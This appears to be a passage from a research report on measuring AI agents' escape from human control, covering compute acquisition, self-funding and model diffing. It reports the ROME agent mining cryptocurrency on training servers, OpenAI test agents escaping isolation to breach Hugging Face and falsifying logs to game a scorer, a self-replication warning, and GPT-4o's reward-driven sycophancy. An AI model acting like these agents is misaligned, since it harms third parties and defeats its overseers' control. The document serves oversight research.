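In the first population, the same conspicuous agents tend to appear in both logs, so the logs look more complete than they are and the estimate of 4,000 is too low. In the second, each company mostly records a different kind of agent, so the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. If an analyst could sort the agents into the right groups, applying the formula to each group separately would give the correct totals, except that they would still omit agents that can't appear in either log.

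Matching the logs is also difficult. If the analyst fails to recognise half of the 50 shared agents, the estimate doubles to 8,000. Common identifiers would solve this, but unregistered agents are the least likely to carry them. Network addresses are a weak substitute because they can change, and several users may share one. The logs should also cover the same days, because an agent that stopped on Monday cannot appear in a log that starts on Tuesday.

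An unregistered agent may still have a responsible owner. The analyst could try to reach the owners of 100 agents picked at random from the 850 recorded. If nobody answered for 20 of them, the same proportion of 4,000 would be 800 agents with no reachable owner. The true number could well be higher, because agents that avoid both logs may also have owners who are harder to find.

### Privacy

Linking agents to people can cause harm even if the register is accurate. Chan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that less anonymity could endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage people from expressing new ideas. The 2024 paper adds that businesses could track an ID from site to site, as they do with cookies, and that governments could force deployers to reveal who uses particular systems.

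One reply is that an agent can be linked to a person without publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to someone with a good reason to need it, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. An ID could also confirm that a real person is responsible for the agent and reveal nothing else. Another reply is to ask for IDs only where agents could do serious harm, such as in large financial transactions. In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments and thought instances without IDs should still have access to services.

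These replies answer much of the objection, but not all of it. An intermediary that holds everyone's name is an attractive target, and Moltbook exposed agent owners' email addresses through a single configuration mistake. Limiting IDs to high-stakes uses protects more people but leaves many agents out of any register, so estimates like the one above would still be needed.

Counting unresponsive owners takes less personal information than an investigation does. The intermediary could message every owner once a quarter and publish only the number who failed to reply, without giving anyone their names.

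## Computing power that agents direct or take

An agent whose owner has disappeared still has to run on somebody's processors, so computing power is another place to look for a loss of human control. But "compute controlled by agents" can mean three different things:

1. Computing that agents run on, because people assigned processors to them.
2. Computing that agents allocate within a budget people set, for example when an agent decides which of ten experiments gets the next hundred processors.
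3. Computing that agents acquire, either by taking it without permission or by paying for it with money they have earned.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 processors, and agents run on 600 of them. The laboratory lets the agents decide how to use 100 processors, and they use 60 to train small models and 40 to run helper agents. The running share is then 60%, the allocated share is 10%, and the share that agents have obtained for themselves is 0%. The first two overlap because the 40 processors that run helpers count in both.

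The share of computing power used to run agents mostly shows how much people use them, and it would rise if the laboratory signed up more customers. The share that agents allocate is better evidence about selection, because an agent that decides which models to train also decides which variants leave descendants. People can still take back the processors counted in either share. GovAI's breakdown of computing by activity would help measure the first share, but measuring the second also requires a record of who chose each job.

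The share of computing power that agents take for themselves is the most direct sign of an ecosystem scenario, because a program that gets its own processors can keep running after people stop supporting it. It is also the hardest sign to measure. If a laboratory's agents took control of 50 machines at another company, those machines would not be on the laboratory's own list, and the laboratory would still measure the share as zero. Agents could also take processors inside the laboratory, which would be listed under some other purpose. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, METR concluded in May 2026 that models could already run small rogue deployments inside an AI company.

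### The ROME agent

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes how the team trained ROME, a model for agents that write software and use tools. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses processors to earn digital money.

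The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the alert times with its training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself, although it had not been asked to and did not need to for its tasks. It had diverted some processors from training to mining.

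The team's first warning of the mining came from network traffic flagged by the firewall, not from the training curves that developers watch to see whether a model is improving. A list of processors would probably have missed the mining too, since it would have shown them as busy with their assigned training run. An agent that used spare processors for work needing no outside connection might not have set off the alarm.

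The team's account of the incident omits its date, the amount of computing diverted, and the time between the first mining and the first alert. The account is good evidence that an agent can acquire computing during training, but it can't be used to calculate an acquired share. It also leaves open whether episodes with mining scored better than others. If they did, training would have made mining more common; if not, the mining may have been a by-product that later training would have removed. The team responded by creating training examples in which an agent is tempted to violate security but acts safely.

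### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Agents escaped that isolation and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets.

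The agents were trying to pass the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

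Several people and monitoring systems noticed parts of this before anyone connected them.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use message boards |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security responders, after an automatic alert | Agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary |
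| 5 July | OpenAI's security responders, after an outage | Signs that agents had gained administrator control of a shared software server | OpenAI took the server offline, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Unusual signals in its security data, which an AI system had helped to sort | Hugging Face cut off the intruders and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring software | Unusual account activity on its internal systems | OpenAI investigated, without yet suspecting a link to Hugging Face |
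| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the breach within about two days of the first commands on its machines. OpenAI took nine days from that point, and eight weeks from the sighting in May, to recognise the agents as its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted a faster response.

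Neither company could easily have found the answer in its own records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified the intruder as an autonomous system of agents, but the company could not tell which model the system used or who ran it. OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving but not that they had reached Hugging Face. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) notes that the two investigations met when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. A company that reports an acquired share of zero should therefore also say whether it has compared its records with anyone else's.

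Reconstructing the attack took much more evidence than noticing it. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline, according to which Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by matching its own platform's logs with logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had used.

Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined over 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined the board and 700 took part in the attack. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the material and warn that the AI was often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could cover, which excluded the events in May and the later attack on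 its own systems.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record, apparently to deceive the scorer rather than people. Wijk and colleagues saw only small tests of this kind, though they could have missed more skilful ones. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different logs, but an auditor should not rely on a transcript alone to learn what computing the agent used. Records from the machines, which the agent cannot edit, would be a useful check.

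The incident counts as acquired computing. Agents ran code on 41 machines, but that number doesn't measure how much computing they used there. One agent also took over a program that a customer was running at the cloud company Modal. The agents used these outside machines to run commands and pass on data, but they still depended on OpenAI to run the models that directed the work. A large group of agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators do not know, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the stoppage and partly to the agents' failure to find anything useful about the scorer.

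This was still a breeder scenario under the definition that both sides of the evolvable AI dispute accept, because OpenAI could end the agents' activity by stopping its tests. But it could do so only after it understood what was happening, and it had trouble finding every copy. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the model family responsible, but on 29 July the company found and stopped another version with little traffic. The measurement of the running share had therefore been incomplete, although this should be the simplest of the three shares to measure.

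On 19 July, agents running on a different model recovered material left behind by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the software server. This form of inheritance would not appear in a family tree of models, because the useful trait was in files on a server. During its cleanup, OpenAI also removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A review of acquired computing should therefore cover leftover files and accounts as well as running programs.

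The incident is a poor guide to how often agents take computing power in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's own later results, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test. Research agents often run without those protections, so acquired computing power is still most likely to appear first among them.

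### Anthropic's warning about self-replication

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic warned that AI models might be able to replicate themselves across the internet by the end of the year if small models kept improving at their past rate. Anthropic suggested that such a system could take over cheap internet-connected devices, resist removal, and break into data centres for more computing power.

The tests behind the warning were more limited. Hindustan Times' *Claude maker Anthropic warns AI models can replicate themselves by 2026 end* (2026) reports that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate tasks that replication requires but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Antena 3's *Modelele AI ar putea ajunge să se multiplice singure pe televizoare* reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed.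 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse the July attack.

*AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes another test, in which Anthropic ran a small Google model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 cheap Android television boxes. Some experts replied that models are too big to move around efficiently and could not find enough computing power to operate independently. Size is a serious obstacle for the largest models, but it only slows down small ones. At four bits per parameter, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up 13 gigabytes, or just under one gigabyte on each of 15 boxes, and would take nearly three hours to send over a connection of 10 megabits a second. A model with a trillion parameters would take more than four and a half days to send and would need over 500 such boxes.

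A replicator would also have to gain devices faster than their owners cleaned them up. A simplified network cannot show how quickly a model would take over other people's real devices.

Some critics also accused Anthropic of "vendor exaggeration". A company that sells AI may benefit from making it sound powerful, but its motives don't affect whether the tests are sound, which other researchers could settle by repeating them. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems because ordinary computer worms have spread without human help for decades. Anthropic answers that an AI system could work out how to attack a device it had never encountered.

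Anthropic expects slow replicators to appear before faster ones that can attack better-defended machines. If that order is right, the number of replicators on weak devices would be a useful early warning of the faster ones.

### Whether an agent can pay for itself

An agent can copy itself without copying a model. *Personality self-replicators* points out that agents like those built on OpenClaw consist of a few text files and use a separate model to think. Copying the files is far easier than moving a 13-gigabyte model, but each copy relies more on outside resources. It has to pay for them unless it steals access to a model or runs on a machine that somebody else pays for.

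The self-funding ratio compares what an agent earns with what its computing costs:

$$\text{self-funding ratio} = \frac{\text{earnings after all other costs}}{\text{computing bill}}$$

An agent that runs an online shop might sell $1,000 of goods a month, spend $900 on stock and fees, and use $200 of computing. It has $100 left after stock and fees to cover the $200 computing bill, a ratio of 0.5, so somebody has to supply the other $100. Dividing total sales by the computing bill would instead give a ratio of 5 and make the agent look very profitable. At a ratio of 1, after other costs, the agent could keep running with no outside support. At 2, it could also pay for a copy of itself, but if the copy competed for the same customers and each earned half as much, both would fall back to 1.

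In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude ran an automated shop in the company's office for about a month. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the computing costs, so the ratio of the shop's income to those costs can't be calculated from it. A high ratio would not have shown that Claude was independent, since an ordinary vending machine can also be profitable. The ratio would indicate a loss of control only if the agent could also spend the money on computing without anyone's approval.

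An agent that steals computing power can keep running even if it earns less than that power would cost to rent. If it mines $20 of cryptocurrency on processors that would cost $200 to rent, its ratio at market prices is 0.1, which suggests it could not survive, but it pays nothing and can continue until the owner notices. Security records are therefore still needed to track stolen computing, although the ratio is informative when agents buy it.

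Cheaper computing raises the ratio even if the agent earns no more. The shop agent with $100 to spare could support itself if its computing bill fell from $200 to $100, so this is a real change, unlike the effect of prices on the capital share.

Payment companies can see much of what an agent earns, and cloud and model companies can see what its computing costs. Someone would have to link the two accounts, which is easier if cloud customer checks have established who holds them. The most informative figure would be the number of agents that can spend their own earnings and whose ratio of earnings to computing costs has stayed above 1 for several months. The average ratio across all agents could stay well below 1 even while a few supported themselves.

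## GPT-4o's flattery and the goblin habit in OpenAI's models

A company can control every processor its models run on and still release a model with a habit that nobody planned. OpenAI has described two such habits in its models. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In late 2025, newer models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The flattery did more harm, but the goblin habit is easier to trace from one model to the next.

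### How user ratings entered the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers take a pre-trained model, train it on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, with several reward signals to score its answers. Among other things, the signals cover whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

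The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while signals based on users' approval score the frank answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. Two teams each propose moving 20% of the total weight to the approval signals.

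| Weight on users' approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% (one change) | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% (both changes) | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, so each team's test looks fine. With both, training favours flattery.

OpenAI did not publish the real weights or a comparison that left out one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Research on other models has not settled how much users' preferences matter either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that stronger optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those that score highly, whereas *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), as its title indicates, disputes that preferences are to blame. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026)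 reports that one team found sycophancy in models that had only been pre-trained, but that the finding did not hold for OpenAI's base models. A model could learn to flatter from human writing and then flatter more because users reward it. Each GPT-4o update involved new training after pre-training, so the April increase probably arose in that later training, even if the tendency began in pre-training.

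### Why the update shipped

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how OpenAI chose the version it released. Engineers made many candidates and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. Four employees said users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

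Results from offline tests, which need no live users, also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

Expert testers talk to each new model at length before launch. According to OpenAI, some thought HH's behaviour felt slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these sessions. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal tests. The channel matters because a trait is unchosen only if the developer did not knowingly accept it, and managers who had read the channel would have accepted at least the risk. OpenAI launched HH because the users who tried it had responded well, and later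 called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's rules already discouraged flattery. The 11 April version of its *Model Spec* (2025), published two weeks before the update, called for the model to be a "firm sounding board" for people's ideas and not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku without the usual five-seven-five syllable pattern, and a reply that only praises the poem breaks the rule. After the update, a user mockingly asked ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea had potential.

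People could override the rule against sycophancy only with explicit instructions, so a user who wanted nothing but praise could ask for it. The ratings, however, pushed the model towards praising everyone, including people who had never asked. OpenAI also found that the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The section on sycophancy did not mention these behaviours.

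### How far OpenAI could undo it

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, 25 April, and users complained immediately. On Sunday night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this fast because it ran every copy of the model.

But the version they restored, called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG, released in late March, had brought gains in maths, science and coding. Flattery thus survived because it came with traits that OpenAI wanted, much as a harmful gene can spread because it sits close to a useful one. OpenAI had removed the April increase in flattery within days, but it didn't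 replace GG until August, more than four months after GG's release, when it introduced GPT-5 as a less validating default model.

GG and HH shared this trait, which suggests inheritance, but it may not have passed through GG's parameters. If engineers built both versions from the same pre-trained model with similar data and rewards, these could have produced the fault twice. Restoring an old version removes a fault only if the old version lacks it, and the next update can bring the fault back unless engineers also change the training.

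### Where the goblins came from

The models' habit of mentioning creatures first became clear in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Even a word that has nearly tripled in frequency can still be rare, and the company saw little cause for alarm.

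The habit was more noticeable in GPT-5.4, a few months later. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user called pants2 estimated that the word "goblin" came up in over half of their conversations, in phrases such as "hiding exclusions like little goblins".

OpenAI then looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", was instructed to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Those figures imply that Nerdy mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

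Playful instructions could explain only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, so the company had been rewarding these words without knowing it.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, both rates would have tripled if mentions had risen from 100 to 300 per 10,000 Nerdy answers and from 2 to 6 per 10,000 ordinary ones. OpenAI concluded that the style had spread from the Nerdy training.

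The habit could also pass through training data. OpenAI reuses some answers that its models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. If a rewarded answer mentions a goblin, the model can learn to mention goblins too. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had.

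This is good evidence that the habit carried over between versions. It is less certain how, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have acted on it directly. Training one copy of the model without the creature examples and another without the reward would separate their effects, but OpenAI reported no such experiment.

### Finding and removing the habit

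Outsiders could confirm the goblin habit only by examining enough ordinary conversations. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, found that GPT-5.5 used more creature words than its predecessors. But in a test for *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, GPT-5.5 mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The tester took the results as evidence that reward training wasn't the cause, but OpenAI's explanation soon pointed to reward training. Ten answers would usually miss a habit that appears in one answer in a hundred.

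Word counts also include legitimate uses. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression with little connection to what the conversation needs, so mentioning a goblin in a fantasy story is not a tic. OpenAI found that most of its models' mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These steps came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction. OpenAI's account has no figures for models trained after these changes, so it does not show whether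 they worked.

### Selection by users or engineering error

Users did little to select for the goblin habit. OpenAI's reward favoured some answers over others during training, but no model left more successors because it talked about goblins, so in the Price equation the habit's growth counts as transmission. A badly designed reward explains nearly all of the habit, and engineers could correct the reward once they identified the problem.

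Users had more influence on GPT-4o. Their ratings helped train it, and their behaviour in the A/B test then helped HH beat the other candidates. The second step was selection among whole variants, although managers still made the decision and could reverse it.

The newsletter Interconnects treats the episode, which lasted about three and a half days, mainly as a failure of measurement. OpenAI had no test that showed something was wrong with the model. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a release over it even when users like the new version. If a missing test was the whole problem, those changes should solve it.

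The tech writer Zvi Mowshowitz saw a deeper cause, "optimizing for engagement", as quoted in Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025). Two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) support the idea that users reward flattery. Participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than those of a less sycophantic one, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The second figure measures stated intentions, not what people later did. But *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery, stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. A trial of a few days may record users' pleasure at being praised but miss a later loss of trust. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,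 OpenAI acknowledges that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The reaction to GPT-5 is stronger evidence of lasting pressure from users. Some found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month the company brought back a warmer tone because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Warmth is not the same as sycophancy, and OpenAI chose this change knowingly, so it does not count as an unchosen trait. But it shows that users' preferences kept pushing OpenAI toward friendlier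 models after engineers had corrected the original mistake.

Sycophancy is also common outside OpenAI. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a comparison of 11 models. In 48% of cases, the models sided with the user in a moral conflict, whichever party the user was. Shared pressure from users or similar training data could produce this, and a single comparison cannot show whether the trait is spreading.

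The April update is therefore best understood as an engineering error that users' preferences made more likely and could help cause again. OpenAI did not lose control over copying, since it chose which version to release and when to withdraw it.

OpenAI could measure the selection pressure toward sycophancy from its own A/B tests. For each pair of candidates, it would record which was more sycophantic, which one users returned to more often, and which one the company released. If users returned more often to the more sycophantic candidate in 14 of 20 trials, the result could still be chance, since a result at least that lopsided would occur about 6% of the time if users were indifferent to sycophancy. A similar proportion over 200 trials would be hard to attribute to chance. Comparing users' choices with the release decisions would show how often managers had overruled users.

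## Comparing model versions with written specifications

OpenAI checked how often its models mentioned goblins only because a researcher had happened to notice a few. A developer could look for unchosen traits more systematically in four steps:

1. Before training starts, write down the changes that the training should produce, with a size for each where possible, and any side effects that managers are willing to accept.
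2. Give the same prompts to the old and new versions under the same settings.
3. List the differences between the replies, including differences that nobody predicted.
4. Sort the differences into intended, knowingly accepted and unchosen.

If people list the intended changes after seeing the results, they can present almost any difference as planned. The prompts also have to stay the same across versions. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool for comparing versions of programs that classify text. The tool stores the test set with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. In a pilot covering three updates, it flagged 16 cases in which a new version performed worse on altered inputs than the old one, a kind of decline that an overall accuracy score may not show.

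The differences below are invented.

| Difference in the new version | What the company's records contain | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Replies are 20% shorter | A training plan, dated before the run, with a target of 15–25% | Intended |
| It refuses more questions about medicines | A release memo that reports the increase and gives reasons for accepting it | Knowingly accepted |
| It brings up sailing in unrelated answers | Nothing | Unchosen |
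| It agrees with more false claims | Messages from two worried engineers, but no decision | Disputed |

OpenAI was in roughly the last position when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The records also need dates, because an unchosen trait becomes an accepted one if the developer discovers it and keeps the model in service. Without dates, a company could reduce its count of unchosen traits to zero by writing memos that accept them after the fact.

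### Gaps in a specification

The first step may still be necessary when a model has a published specification, because the document can fail to settle how the model should behave in some situations. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such situations in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, an AI model wrote a request that brought the two values into conflict, along with variants that leaned towards one value or the other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. This process produced over 410,000 scenarios, and the team used a varied subset of 300,000 to measure disagreement.

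Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. For each request, Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores on each value and counted disagreement as high if the larger one was at least 1.5. Six models scoring 6 and six scoring 3 would just reach that level. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, or about 73%, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000. These requests were meant to be difficult, so ordinary ones would produce much less disagreement.

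The team also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification that was public at the time, with three AI judges voting on each answer. All five models failed together in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, but in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly. If models trained on the same rules answer differently and all fail, the fault probably lies in the rules. For example, the specification requires models to assume that users mean well and to withhold dangerous information. When a request could come from either a researcher or an attacker, any answer may break one of those rules.

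Other gaps are harder to notice because every model passes. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the judges passed them all. If a new version stopped suggesting alternatives, users would get less help and a compliance check would show no change.

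Models can also agree with one another and still depart from the specification. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues consider a breach of the rule that models should present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Another rule, on factual accuracy, favors refusing. Only OpenAI's records could show whether anyone decided that the models should refuse.

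The judges also introduce error. Any two agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic while OpenAI's o3 flagged about 36%. An auditor who switched judges between versions could therefore report a change of about 12 points even if the models behaved identically. A specification is useful for spotting some unwanted traits, but the sorting still depends on a dated training plan and a consistent judge.

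### Finding differences nobody thought to test

Model diffing means finding differences between two models without deciding in advance what to look for. The simplest methods compare the models' replies. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model described how each pair of replies differed, software grouped similar descriptions, and an AI judge tested the resulting claims on 500 other prompts. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and used typeset equations about twice as often. Nobody had documented these changes, but Google may still have intended them.

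A fixed set of prompts can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that compare models by writing their own prompts and following up on whatever they notice. One agent found that when asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero male and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the sex and the name. When the team had agents compare a model with itself as a control, the agents rarely reported a difference.

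Both teams tested their methods on a version of Google's Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. Neither method detected the assumption, though both found side effects of the training, such as shorter, less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues later established that the assumption had never appeared in the replies they collected. Google DeepMind blames the test model, arguing that its side effects were more noticeable than the trait it was supposed to have. But a commercial update also changes many things at once, so an obvious change could hide a subtle one there too.

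A model scores every possible next token before it picks one, and comparing these scores between versions provides more evidence. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs two versions on ordinary web text and lists the tokens whose scores increased most often. A model trained on documents about baking, for instance, may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. On models with planted biases, one pass found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases. An outsider can use the method only if the developer provides the scores.

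Other methods compare what happens inside the models. A crosscoder is a program that learns a single dictionary of features for two models, where each feature is a pattern of internal activity associated with a particular concept. Features that matter in only one of the models may explain a difference in behaviour. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models with different designs. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model, which made such features easier to find. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls refusals over copyright, which they had not known to look for. When they strengthened it, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

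However, most features that seemed exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some appeared in only some of the crosscoder's training runs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the crosscoder was trained. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening and confirming its findings with other tests. They suggest it could have flagged GPT-4o's flattery before release, though this is hypothetical.

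Results on specially made test models may also be too optimistic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on a single subject leaves an obvious mark on its internal activity. Kocher and colleagues report that Minder's team considers such models unrealistically easy to diagnose, and that the team's method works less well when the training data also include unrelated text.

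### How many replies a comparison needs

After diffing has suggested a difference, somebody has to find out whether it is real. Suppose that the old version of a model flatters users in 2% of replies and the new one in 3%. The number of replies needed from each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. Setting $z_1$ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting $z_2$ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (the test's power). The formula gives about 3,800 replies per version. With only 380, an auditor would expect about 8 flattering replies from the old version and 11 from the new one, a gap that chance could easily produce.

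A company that tested 1,000 traits in this way would expect about 50 false alarms even if nothing had changed. A strict correction divides the permitted 5% by 1,000, which raises $z_1$ to about 4.06 and the number of replies needed per version to about 11,700. Testing a thousand times as many traits therefore takes only three times as many replies, provided the company can score every reply for every trait. The company could also pick the 20 most promising traits from one batch of replies and test them on a fresh batch, which would need about 7,300 replies per version.

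Rare traits require far more replies. Detecting a rise from 0.02% to 0.03% takes about 390,000 replies per version, even for a single trait. Scoring errors also increase the number needed. If a judge catches 90% of flattering replies but wrongly flags 2% of the others, the measured rates in the original example become about 3.8% and 4.6%, and the number of replies needed more than doubles, to about 8,200 per version. Ten replies to one prompt usually provide less information than single replies to ten different prompts, so repeating prompts is a poor way to reach these totals.

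These figures help explain what diffing agents find. Google DeepMind's agents could request up to five replies to a prompt at a time, and a habit that affects 3% of replies would appear in a set of five only 14% of the time. An agent can easily notice that a model nearly always names its heroes Elias Thorne, but it would probably miss that a model had become slightly more flattering.

### Models that recognise a test

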